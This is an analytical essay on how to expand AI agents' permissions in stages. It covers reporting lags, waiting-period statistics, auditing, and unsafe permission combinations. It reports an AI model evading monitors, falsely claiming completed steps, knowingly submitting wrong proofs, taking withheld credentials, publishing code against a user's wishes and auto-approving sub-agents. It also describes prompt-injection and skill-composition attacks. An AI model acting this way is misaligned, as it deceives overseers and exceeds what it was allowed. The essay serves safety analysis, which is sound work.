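The review found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. However, the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it had not, and it knowingly submitted incorrect proofs on hard mathematics problems. The team recommended going ahead, and internal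 use began on 24 February.

Six weeks later, Anthropic reported a few dozen significant incidents from internal deployment, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In several cases, the model took login credentials from a computer's memory after Anthropic had deliberately withheld them. The model also published internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. Automated monitoring of internal use gave a rough idea of how rare such behaviour was.

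| Behaviour | Example | Share of the model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round restrictions | Searching for credentials that it had not received | Less than 0.01% |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Writing a script that pressed the approval key on the new agent's behalf | Less than 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty | Labelling a real action a "dry run", then calling it an accident | Less than 0.0002% |
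| Unauthorised data transfer | Showing employees confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open | Less than 0.0002% |

Anthropic states that the review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in later monitored use. It gives several reasons. The automated auditor cannot easily simulate very long working sessions, where the worst behaviour occurred, and finding rare behaviour takes many sessions. Restricting the model to a few testers also reduced the variety of work it did. The team had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on blatant failures.

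The rarest behaviour occurred in one response in 500,000 (0.0002%), so a review of 50,000 typical responses would have had less than a 10% chance of containing an example. More testing time would have helped only if the testers had also recreated the long, varied sessions in which the problems arose.

Meanwhile, the staff came to trust the model because it was more reliable than earlier models and behaved better on almost every measure. They used it widely, often with more access and less human involvement than its predecessors had. In effect, they were widening its permissions while evidence about the previous level was still coming in. Evidence of success also tends to arrive sooner than evidence of problems. An engineer can tell within minutes that a program works, but may never notice that the agent used someone else's credentials to finish it.

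The trust had some basis, since Anthropic found that every version of Mythos Preview it used was less inclined to take unwanted actions than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The risk increased because of what the model could do and what people used it for. An approval check that tested only whether the new model misbehaved less often would have correctly found that it did, but would have missed the increase in risk.

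Anthropic considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with trial runs on earlier versions and more tests inside its real agent tools. This seems right, since a day's delay does little harm and the review picked up milder forms of some later problems. But as a basis for deciding whether to go ahead, the review could rule out only problems that testers could provoke in a day.

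### How much harm has happened by the time of the report?

The average number of harmful events that decision-makers don't yet know about is the number of tasks per day times the rate of harmful events per task times the lag in days. For the coding agent with a ten-day lag, this is 2,000 × 1/10,000 × 10, or about 2. If the next step raises use tenfold before the report arrives, and the agent works at that level for all ten days, the number is about 20.

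| Signal lag | Unknown events at 2,000 tasks a day | Unknown events at 20,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10 days | 2 | 20 |
| 90 days | 18 | 180 |

The 90-day row is roughly the lag for the earliest of the incidents that Anthropic found in July.

The same arithmetic shows how little a company may know at a gate. After a fourteen-day stage with a ten-day reporting lag, only reports about the first four days have arrived. On average, the agent has caused 2.8 harmful events and the company has received reports of 0.8 of them. If the events occur independently, there is about a 45% chance that the company has heard of none by the time it reaches the gate.

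These figures are based on an event rate that stays the same after the expansion, although a new permission may well raise it. They also exclude events that nobody ever discovers, which accumulate. A leaked customer database and a broken button each count as one event, so a company needs separate estimates for harms that differ greatly in severity.

A long lag can cause little harm if harmful events are rare. Contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms produced about 133 million exchanges in eleven months without the usual safeguards, apparently with no serious misuse, so the rate of such misuse must have been very low. But when a stage begins, the rate of harmful events is usually what a company knows least about.

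### Harms that outlast any practical wait

Some harms take longer to appear than any company would wait before widening permissions. Suppose the coding agent gains permission to deploy code by itself and soon afterward, on day 45, rewrites the program that restores the company's backups. The new version passes its tests but fails on very large databases, and nobody needs to restore one until nine months later. By then the agent has done another 540,000 tasks, and if one in 10,000 introduced a similar flaw, the product contains about 54 more flaws.

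To allow for failures that take this long to appear, the company would have to wait nine months after each of its four permissions, or three years in total. Even that would not be enough for code that runs only in a rare emergency. The model would probably be out of date before the evidence arrived. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February 2026, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 before the end of that year. A flaw found after nine months may therefore be better evidence about a retired model than about the one being considered for the next permission.

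Waiting works better for harms that appear quickly, because a company can at least estimate how long to wait. For slow harms, people have to look for the flaw before it causes a failure. Anthropic relies partly on people and AI systems that check old code, either during related work or while hunting for bugs. Its staff have a reason to check because they know that Mythos Preview sometimes writes vulnerable code.

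Such reviews are most likely to find the kinds of mistakes that reviewers already expect, and would have more trouble with a flaw that a model had hidden on purpose. Anthropic's risk assessment includes the possibility that a model hides a weakness in code that a later misaligned model could use. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Mythos Preview to be very low, but such a weakness would cause no visible failure until a model used it.

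## How long should the wait between steps be?

For harms that surface within days or weeks, a company can calculate how long to wait. It first has to decide what rate of harmful events is unacceptable. The rest is mostly arithmetic, but an AI agent can easily violate the assumptions behind it.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent has the same small chance p of causing a harmful event in every task, and no task influences another. The chance of completing n tasks without a harmful event is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, this chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n tasks without a harmful event, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n, because a higher p would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

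Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made it well known among doctors with a 1983 article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

If the company with the coding agent wants to rule out a rate above 1 harmful event in 10,000 tasks, it needs about 30,000 tasks without one. At 2,000 tasks a day, that takes 15 days, which is three times the average gap between harmful events at that rate. The same multiple applies to any rate, so ruling out a rate of one event a month takes three months without an event.

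An agent that causes a harmful event once a week would still pass this test about 12% of the time, so the bound is weaker than it sounds. The test can also fail a good agent. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of what the company allows, the agent has a 26% chance of causing at least one event in 30,000 tasks.

The record also covers only the permissions the agent had at the time. Thirty thousand clean tasks without web access don't show what the agent will do once it has that access. They do give the company reason to think that the current stage is sound and that it isn't adding a new permission on top of a problem it hasn't noticed.

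### Adding the lag

The 15-day figure is based on the assumption that the company hears of every harmful event immediately. *Matured exposure* accounts for late reports by weighting each task by the chance that a problem in it would have surfaced by now.

Suppose reporting delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten days. A task from s days ago then has a weight of 1 − e^(−s/10). A task from yesterday counts for about 0.1, one from ten days ago for 0.63 and one from a month ago for 0.95. Adding up these weights over a stage of T days gives:

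matured exposure = 2,000 × (T − 10(1 − e^(−T/10)))

After 15 days the agent has done 30,000 tasks, but the matured exposure is only about 14,500. If no reports have come in, the company can rule out rates above about 1 in 4,800, which is twice the limit it wanted. Matured exposure reaches 30,000 after about 24 days.

If monitoring would eventually catch only half of all harmful events, each task provides half as much evidence, and the company needs a matured exposure of 60,000, which takes about 40 days. The company has to measure the share that monitoring catches, for instance by planting test events, because it cannot infer that share from a clean record.

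The calculation also depends on how the delays vary around their average.

| Average reporting delay | Wait if every event eventually surfaces | Wait if half do | Wait if every report takes exactly the average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16 days | 31 days | 16 days |
| 10 days | 24 days | 40 days | 25 days |
| 90 days | 57 days | 85 days | 105 days |

In the last row, the company needs to wait only 57 days even though the average delay is 90, because an exponential distribution includes many short delays. A bad agent would probably have produced a few early reports by day 57. If every report took exactly 90 days, the company would hear nothing until day 90.

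Anthropic's experience in July was closer to the second case, since its staff found three incidents in a single search. A company that estimates its average delay from past reports will also tend to underestimate it, because the slowest reports have not arrived yet. Unless the company has a long history of reports, it should probably use the last column for planning.

### When the assumptions fail

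The calculation assumes independent tasks, a constant rate and a system that stays the same.

Tasks are often not independent. An agent that updates the same library in ten products may make the same mistake in all ten or in none. If all its work came in batches like that, 30,000 tasks would amount to 3,000 independent trials, and the wait would grow from 15 days to 150.

The rate also depends on the kind of work. As with Mythos Preview, long sessions and breakdowns can bring out behaviour that ordinary work does not. If the coding agent spends two quiet weeks on short bug fixes, the company learns little about how the agent behaves in long sessions or during breakdowns.

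If the company updates the model on day 12, it has two short records, one for each version, instead of one long one. It might argue that most of the old evidence is still valid after a small update, but that is a judgement, and the strict approach is to restart the wait. If it restarts after every update, a company that updates its model monthly has just enough time to complete a 24-day wait but can never complete a 40-day one.

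Even if all the assumptions hold, waiting cannot rule out very rare events. Suppose the company wants to show that the agent will delete the main database and its backups in fewer than 1 in 10 million tasks. It needs 30 million clean tasks, which would take about 41 years at 2,000 a day.

A large developer could shorten the wait by pooling its customers' records. If their agents do two million tasks a day in total, 30 million tasks take 15 days. But the customers would have to run the same model with similar permissions and report what went wrong. A pooled record can also contain less evidence than its size suggests. Anthropic scanned 133 million contractor exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. If the scan missed nothing, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of such misuse of about 1 in 44 million exchanges. But misuse depends mostly on the user, and only about 50,000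 people had access, so counting by person gives a bound of about 1 in 17,000 people.

For very rare disasters, a company therefore needs some other protection, such as keeping the backups where the agent cannot reach them.

### How cancer trials handle late side effects

Doctors who test new cancer treatments have a similar problem. In early trials, they look for the highest dose at which the share of patients with serious side effects stays acceptable, often around a quarter. In the continual reassessment method, which John O'Quigley and colleagues introduced in 1990, statisticians model risk as a curve that rises with dose and re-estimate it as results come in. Each new patient gets the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the acceptable share.

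This works well if side effects appear within a few weeks, but after radiotherapy they can take months. If doctors had to watch each patient for six months before treating the next, a trial with 24 patients would last 12 years.

Ying Kuen Cheung and Rick Chappell proposed a solution in 2000, the *time-to-event continual reassessment method*. It lets new patients join while doctors are still watching earlier ones, and gives partly observed patients partial weight. Call F the chance that a patient at a given dose has a serious side effect within six months. The statisticians look for the curve that makes the results so far most likely, and each patient contributes one factor to that likelihood:

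- A patient who has had a serious side effect contributes F, however early it happened.
- A patient who has completed six months without one contributes 1 − F.
- A patient who has completed two months without one contributes 1 − F/3, because a third of the period has passed.

If F were 30%, the second patient's factor would be 0.7 and the third's 0.9. A factor nearer to 1 has less influence on the estimate, so two good months count in the dose's favour, but much less than six do. In the simplest version, the weight grows at a constant rate over time. Statisticians can also base the weight on when side effects have appeared in practice.

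Matured exposure uses the same idea and has the same weakness. If patients join much faster than side effects appear, many short follow-ups can together support a higher dose before any patient has been observed for long. Trial designers often require a minimum observation period for this reason.

An AI agent is an extreme case of fast enrolment. If the company ran enough copies of its coding agent to do 620,000 tasks in one day, the formula would give a matured exposure of 30,000 by that evening. That result depends entirely on the assumption that about 5% of the reports arrive on the first day, and if none do, the company has learned nothing by then.

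In other ways trials are easier. Doctors examine every patient on a schedule, whereas nobody rechecks each of the agent's tasks. A trial has a fixed observation period, but the flaw in a backup program can surface at any time. The drug also stays the same throughout the trial. One patient's side effect doesn't cause another's, but a single malicious web page could mislead hundreds of copies of an agent on the same morning.

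The risks in the two problems also differ in size. A few dozen patients can give a useful estimate of a risk near 25%, but not of a risk near 1 in 10,000. Doses also have a natural order, so results at a low dose help to estimate the risk at a higher one. Web access and permission to deploy code aren't different amounts of the same thing, so a company can use the weighting from these trials but not their curve relating dose to risk.

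### Looking at the data more than once

The 3/n bound applies when a company decides beforehand how many tasks to count. In practice, companies check their dashboards every day, which is sensible because they may need to stop the agent. But if they also use the results to choose when to count, the bound no longer applies.

Suppose the company resets its counter after every harmful event and expands the agent's permissions as soon as it has 30,000 clean tasks in a row. This rule is weaker than it sounds, because an agent with a harmful event rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 tasks will eventually pass by chance. Even if reports arrive instantly, the agent will pass after about 95 days on average and will cause about 19 harmful events in that time.

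A more careful company can make a milder version of the same mistake. It plans for 30,000 clean tasks but sees one harmful event, so it extends the stage to about 47,000 tasks. One event in 47,000 again gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. If there are two events by then, it extends the stage to 63,000, and if there are three by 63,000, to 78,000. Each of these bounds would be correct if the company had planned to check only at that point. But an agent with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 gets four chances to pass, and the probability that it passes at one of them is about 11%, not 5%.

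A *sequential test* allows for repeated looks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version in the 1940s. The company names a rate it would refuse, say 1 in 10,000, and a rate it would be happy with, say 1 in 100,000. It then keeps a running score of how much better the good rate explains the record than the bad one:

- The score starts at zero and rises by 0.00009 with each unit of matured exposure, the difference between the two rates.
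- Each harmful event lowers it by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, because an event is ten times as likely at the bad rate.
- The company may expand when the score reaches 3, which means that the record is about twenty times as likely at the good rate.

An agent whose rate is 1 in 10,000 or worse has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 3, no matter how often the company checks. Wald's full test also has a lower limit, at which the company gives up on the expansion.

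The extra protection adds little waiting time. With no harmful events, the coding agent needs a matured exposure of about 33,000 instead of 30,000, so the wait grows from 24 days to 26. Each harmful event adds about 26,000 to the required exposure, or roughly 13 days to the wait. A good agent can therefore still pass after one unlucky event, and nobody has to argue at the gate about whether the event should count.

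The 5% applies to each gate. If the agent were unacceptably risky at all four stages, the chance that it would get through at least one gate would be about 19%. A company can use a stricter limit at each gate, but the wait will then be longer.

### Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90

Most of the waiting rules that AI companies and governments have discussed in public are instead measured in days. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the wait may grow longer, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

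The rule delays only one use of the model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that staff may use the model for security, alignment and safety work as soon as Anthropic has cleared it for internal use.

In the same essay, Amodei asked Congress for a longer wait that would bind every frontier company. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days and apply to models with significantly greater capabilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), a government agency could extend it substantially, with narrow exceptions for safety work.

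Both waits are meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build even better ones. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Mathur says the legal wait is also meant to give researchers more time to assess a new system.

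Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, have a model of how AI research might speed up, which can help estimate how much the waits would slow things down. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the model to estimate when AI could fully automate AI research and when it could do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the latest version to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

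| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

These figures are very uncertain, and since they come from one family of models, their agreement is not independent confirmation. But the explanation for the small effect seems sound. Gould and Bostock point out that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

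Lifland also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. In practice, developers could weaken the rule by arguing that each new version is not a significant advance. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice for longer ones, but wants more than 90 days.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is far harsher. He supposes that AI gets beyond human control after six more generations of Claude and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its competitors have to. Amodei would presumably answer that a company that slows down alone mostly gives up its lead, but that doesn't make 14 days long enough to find out what a new model does.

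Rules meant for testing tend to set longer waits. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Fourteen calendar days contain only ten business days, but the comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, whose staff can start testing before training ends and continue after the wait.

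### Can outsiders check the wait?

Critics also doubt that anyone outside Anthropic could tell whether it keeps to the 14 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software engineer who uses coding agents every day, objects that Amodei's essay names no one to check the dates, record which jobs used the new model or publish that record. Anthropic also decides which work is exempt as safety research. The engineer compares the rule to a file of instructions for a coding agent, and describes an agent that ignored an instruction in capital letters and twice pushed code to a shared server.

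The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* made a broader objection in September, after Amodei's first essay on the subject. Arms-control treaties could limit missiles because satellites could count them, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

That objection applies more to a limit on the rate of progress than to a waiting period. There is no agreed way to measure how fast AI improves itself, but someone with access to the company's records could check whether a given model worked on a given kind of research before a given date.

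Amodei's answer to such doubts is embedded evaluators, which he proposed in the September essay. These outsiders would have ongoing access much like an employee's. They could check in detail whether a company follows its stated practices, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Tech Trenches acknowledges that, according to the November essay, an evaluator could judge the line between safety and capabilities research. But evaluators could be able to check the wait between steps without being assigned to do so.

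Evaluators may also get less access than promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the evaluators but argues that companies have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. The evaluator METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October, and Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic removed from the published findings most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

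*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how an auditor could check that a developer waits. The waiting period starts when the developer files a model's hash with the auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the model's exact weights, so the auditor would notice if the developer later substituted a different version. For a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later, staff could use the model only for safety testing. The auditor could allow one named version to be used earlier in an emergency, for example if a harmful model were already causing damage and the new one could counter it.

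This sets when the wait begins, which Anthropic's wording doesn't specify. Training has no obvious end date, because developers often keep adjusting a model after they start using it.

An auditor would still need to know what the model did during the wait. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work, including who started each job, which model it used and what other jobs it launched, and that a third-party auditor verify the log. They designed this mainly to measure how much computing power goes into making models more capable, but they argue that it could also verify waiting periods, by letting the auditor search for capabilities research that used the new model too early.

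Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic scheme would not work against a company determined to cheat, which might run jobs on outside computers or label capabilities research as something else. They think extra measures could keep the error in the computing figures to about 6%. Even an error that small could matter during a waiting period, since a new model might do a lot of useful research with a few per cent of a company's computers.

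None of this suggests that Anthropic will break its rule, but for now outsiders have to trust it to follow the rule. Amodei himself argues that people should not rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

### Counting days or counting tasks

How much the coding agent's company would learn in 14 days depends heavily on how busy the agent was. The figures below assume an average reporting delay of ten days, no reports of harm and monitoring that eventually catches everything.

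| Tasks a day | Rates that 14 clean days rule out | Days needed to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Above 1 in 430 | 160 |
| 2,000 | Above 1 in 4,300 | 24 |
| 20,000 | Above 1 in 43,000 | 6 |

At 2,000 tasks a day, 60 clean days would rule out rates above about 1 in 33,000, and 90 clean days would rule out rates above about 1 in 53,000. That is good evidence for an ordinary coding agent. It would not have been enough to rule out the rarest behaviour Anthropic found in Mythos Preview, which occurred in about 1 in 500,000 responses. Ruling out a rate that low takes 1.5 million clean responses.

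Matured exposure is therefore the better unit for deciding whether there is enough evidence to continue. But it's a bad unit for slowing a company down, because the company can shorten the wait by running more copies of the agent. Amodei wants a speed limit, and a fixed number of days makes sense for that purpose. A fixed wait is also much easier to write into law and to check, since an auditor needs only dates, not an estimate of how long reports take.

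Some proposals limit capability instead of setting a wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses a freeze, under which companies could not use any model above a chosen level of capability for AI research, however long they had waited. This avoids having to decide how many days are enough, but someone then has to measure capability and choose the level.

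The company with the coding agent can require both a minimum number of days and a minimum matured exposure at each gate. The minimum number of days protects it if it has underestimated the reporting delay, and stops it from passing a gate after one very busy afternoon. The minimum exposure stops it from passing a gate after a period of little use, such as a holiday. For example, it could require 25 days and a matured exposure of 33,000, and use the sequential test to deal with any harmful events. With four permissions to grant, the waits would add up to more than three months.

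The company should also count only tasks that resemble the work it is about to allow. During Anthropic's 14 days, a new model may already be doing safety research inside the company. If that goes well, Anthropic learns more about how the model behaves in safety research than about how it would behave with the larger experiments and computing budgets of capabilities work.

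## Why can permissions that are safe alone be unsafe together?

The company with the coding agent might test web access in one trial and access to private data in another, find an acceptable rate of harm in both, and then grant the two together. The rate of harm with both permissions can be much higher than either trial suggests, even if both trials were long enough and run correctly.

### Measuring the interaction

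Call the two permissions A and B, and suppose the agent causes the following numbers of harmful events per 10,000 tasks. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 1 | 2 |
| With A | 2 | 12 |

Each permission alone adds one event to the background rate of 1. If the two additions simply summed, the agent would cause 3 events with both permissions, but it causes 12. The *interaction effect* is the difference, which is 9. Writing R for the rate of harmful events, the formula is:

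R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither) = 12 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 9

The formula adds R(neither) because R(A) and R(B) both include the background rate, so subtracting them removes it once too often.

The agent causes 2 harmful events per 10,000 tasks with either permission alone and 12 with both. If the company accepts up to 5, each permission is acceptable alone, but the two together are not. At 2,000 tasks a day, the agent completes 10,000 tasks every five days.

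The size of the interaction depends on the combined rate expected without it. Each permission alone doubles the background rate, so multiplying their effects gives an expected combined rate of 4 and an excess of 8. A company that counts incidents would more naturally add the effects.

One permission can also make another less risky. Permission to run tests probably makes permission to deploy code safer, because the agent can catch some of its own mistakes. Claude Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked access it needed, so withholding one permission can make the others more dangerous.

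For three permissions, the formula has to remove the effects of every pair as well:

R(A, B and C) − R(A and B) − R(A and C) − R(B and C) + R(A) + R(B) + R(C) − R(none)

If a harm is possible only when the system has all three permissions, the entire risk comes from their interaction, and testing one or two permissions at a time will not reveal it.

### An attack that needs three permissions

The leak imagined earlier, in which a web page tells the coding agent to send out the company's data, is a harm of this kind. If the agent can't read outside text, the attacker who wrote the page can't instruct it. If it can't read private data, it has nothing secret to send, and if it can't make outgoing connections, whatever it collects stays inside the company.

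The software developer Simon Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The attack works because language models follow instructions in the text they read and cannot reliably tell whether an instruction came from their user or from a stranger. Willison also coined the term for this attack, prompt injection.

A single tool can let an agent read untrusted text, open private data, and send that data out. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. The connector let an agent read public bug reports, which anyone can write, open private code, and propose changes where outsiders could see them. Willison's collection *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* also includes a demonstration in which a web page with instructions in tiny type made Google's coding tool Antigravity collect credentials and code and send them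 out.

Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. Vendors sell filters that supposedly catch 95% of such attacks, but he considers that a failing grade in security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried twenty differently worded pages would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's idea, is broader in one way and more permissive in another. It considers three properties:

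- the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

Meta's rule allows an agent at most two of these in one session. An agent that needs all three may not operate autonomously, and a person or another reliable check must validate its actions. Willison's advice rules out the combination even with a filter in place, whereas Meta's rule allows it under supervision. Meta's rule also covers attacks that damage a system without leaking anything.

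That difference matters for the coding agent's fourth permission, to merge and deploy code without approval. This permission lets the agent reach a sensitive system and change it, which are two of Meta's three properties. If the agent can also read web pages, it has all three, and an attacker's instruction could end up as code in the running product. Two of the company's four permissions are therefore enough to break Meta's rule, even though the agent has seen no private data and Willison's combination is incomplete.

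In Meta's example, an internal coding agent can access and change production systems. To stay within the rule, developers filter what the agent reads according to who wrote it. Meta also allows an agent to switch permissions during a session. It could first research a problem on the internet without access to anything private, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The relevant permissions are therefore those the agent has during a session, which may be fewer than all those the company has ever granted it.

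Permissions also overlap in ways their names don't make obvious. An agent that fetches a live web page sends the page's address to an outside computer, and that address can contain stolen data. Permission to read the web therefore includes a way to send data out, unless the agent searches a stored copy, as Codex can. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe agents along seven dimensions, including the trustworthiness of their inputs, their access to sensitive data and their tools. They note that these dimensions are separate in concept but can depend on each other in practice.

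Neither rule protects against an agent's own mistakes. Mythos Preview published internal code on a public website against its user's wishes, and no attacker was involved. Private data and a way to publish it are enough for such an accident. Meta lists agent mistakes among the problems its rule does not solve, along with people approving warnings without reading them.

### A proof that safe parts can make an unsafe whole

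Lists of unsafe combinations, like Willison's and Meta's, come from experience with attacks. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a general method for finding such combinations and proves that checking permissions individually cannot replace it.

Spera represents each capability as a node in a network. Rules connect the nodes, and a rule fires only when all its inputs are present. For the coding agent, three rules might be:

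- Outside text gives an attacker a way to instruct the agent.
- A way to instruct the agent, together with private data, lets the attacker choose which secrets the agent collects.
- Chosen secrets, together with an outgoing connection, produce a leak.

The *closure* of a set of permissions is everything the rules can eventually produce from it. We compute it by starting with the permissions, adding the output of every rule whose inputs are all present, and repeating until nothing new appears. The closure of outside text and private data includes an attacker who can choose secrets, but no leak. Adding the outgoing connection lets the third rule apply, which adds a leak to the closure.

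A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome. Spera's theorem is that two safe sets can form an unsafe set when someone combines them. The proof needs only three nodes, *u*, *v* and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule, which produces *f* from *u* and *v* together:

1. Start with *u* alone. The rule also needs *v*, so it does not fire. The closure is just *u*, which is safe.
2. Start with *v* alone. The rule also needs *u*, so the closure is just *v*, which is safe too.
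3. Start with *u* and *v*. The rule fires and the closure contains *f*, so the combined set is unsafe.

Two sets of permissions that are safe alone can be unsafe together only if some rule needs more than one input. If every rule has only one input, anything the combined set can produce traces back, rule by rule, to a single starting node. Whichever set contained that node could already produce the same outcome alone.

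The proof is short, and Spera acknowledges that logicians and security engineers have long known about the phenomenon. But it shows that a company cannot guarantee that a combination of permissions is safe by checking each one separately, however carefully.

In Spera's model, taking something away from a safe set always leaves a safe set. A company therefore doesn't need a list of every unsafe set, only of the *minimal unsafe combinations*, which become safe if any one part is missing. A set is unsafe exactly when it contains one of them. If the coding agent's company forbids both leaks to an attacker and an attacker's code in its product, it has two minimal unsafe combinations:

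- private data, outside text and an outgoing connection;
- outside text and permission to deploy code.

Of the sixteen possible sets of the agent's four permissions, five contain at least one of these two combinations. The company's planned order would first give the agent an unsafe set at the third gate.

The company can quickly check whether a given combination is minimal by computing the closure of the whole combination, then of the combination with each part removed in turn. A combination of ten permissions needs only eleven closures, and each is easy to compute. Spera therefore seems to be wrong in stating that this check is coNP-complete, which would mean that probably no fast method exists. Finding all the minimal combinations is harder, because a large system can have an enormous number of them.

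A more serious limit is that someone has to know the rules. If nobody at the company realises that a web address can carry data out, the rules will omit it and the method will certify an unsafe set as safe. Spera suggests learning rules from records of what agents have done, but these records are least likely to contain the rare combinations that matter most.

The theorem also concerns which outcomes an agent can reach, not how likely those outcomes are. In the invented example at the start of this section, the agent causes one harmful event per 10,000 tasks with neither permission. The harm is already reachable, so Spera's method would not single out A and B, even though together they make it twelve times as frequent. Conversely, a combination may make possible an outcome that would happen only once in a thousand years. Extending the theory to include probabilities is still an open problem.

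Spera also examined 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a joint dependency, meaning a step that needed several others together. Such a dependency can be harmless, as in Spera's example of a trip to Paris, where an agent can issue an itinerary only after booking both a flight and a hotel. The figure suggests that simple one-input rules would misdescribe many real tasks, but it does not measure how often combinations cause harm.

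### What happens when agents combine harmless skills

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents cause harm by combining *skills* that are harmless alone. Skills are reusable packages of instructions and tools that people install to extend an agent. The tests, called SCR-Bench, ran in simulated environments with mock files, services and approval systems. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent carried out a harmful action, such as changing a setting or approving a request, rather than just describing one.

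The tests cover three mechanisms. In *capability flow*, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. In *trust transfer*, a skill that looks like a security review gives an endorsement, and the agent then installs a harmful skill it would otherwise have refused. In *authorisation confusion*, the agent treats advice as formal approval.

| Mechanism | Average rate of harm without the combination | Average rate with it | Range across models with it |
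|---|---|---|---|
| Capability flow | 0% with the first skill, 1.4% with the second | 33.6% | 0% to 91.5% |
| Trust transfer | 1.1% | 83.9% | 25.2% to 100% |
| Authorisation confusion | 15.7% | 34.0% | 7.3% to 88.4% |

For capability flow, Xie and colleagues tested nine models on 150 pairs of skills, with five trials per case in each condition. In the main test, they gave the agent both skills and an ordinary task without telling it to chain the skills together. The rate of harm was 33.6% with both skills, 0% with one skill alone, 1.4% with the other alone, and 0% with no relevant skill. The interaction effect is therefore 33.6 − 0 − 1.4 + 0 = 32.2 percentage points. Explicit instructions to use both skills raised the rate only to 35.9%, so the agents mostly needed no prompting to connect them.

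The near-zero rates for single skills are less informative than they look. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent found a target and then acted on it, so an agent with just the first skill could hardly have met that condition. The spread between models with both skills is more useful. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed the harmful chain, while DeepSeek-V4 did so in more than nine trials out of ten.

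Claude Opus 4.5 installed the harmful skill in all 401 trust-transfer trials after an endorsement, and in none without one. A company that had tested it only for capability flow would have concluded that it resists dangerous combinations. The trust-transfer comparison is also fairer than the capability-flow comparison, because the agent could have installed the harmful skill with or without the endorsement.

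For authorisation confusion, Xie and colleagues report in their summary that risky approvals rose by 71.8%, which is a relative increase. The approval rate for risky requests rose from 15.7% to 27.0%, an absolute increase of 11.3 percentage points. A relative increase can be large even when the underlying rate is tiny, since a change from 1 in a million to 2 in a million is a rise of 100%. The absolute increase is usually more helpful for deciding whether to grant a permission because it shows how much additional harm to expect.

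The 27.0% rate came from a condition in which the agent received background information related to the decision but no output from another skill. Strongly worded advice from another skill raised the rate to 34.0%, 7 points higher than related background alone. On a subset of 52 cases, plain findings from another skill led to risky approvals 18.4% of the time, compared with 14.6% for unrelated background and 35.1% for related background. So the wording and relevance of what an agent reads seem to matter more here than whether it came from a second skill.

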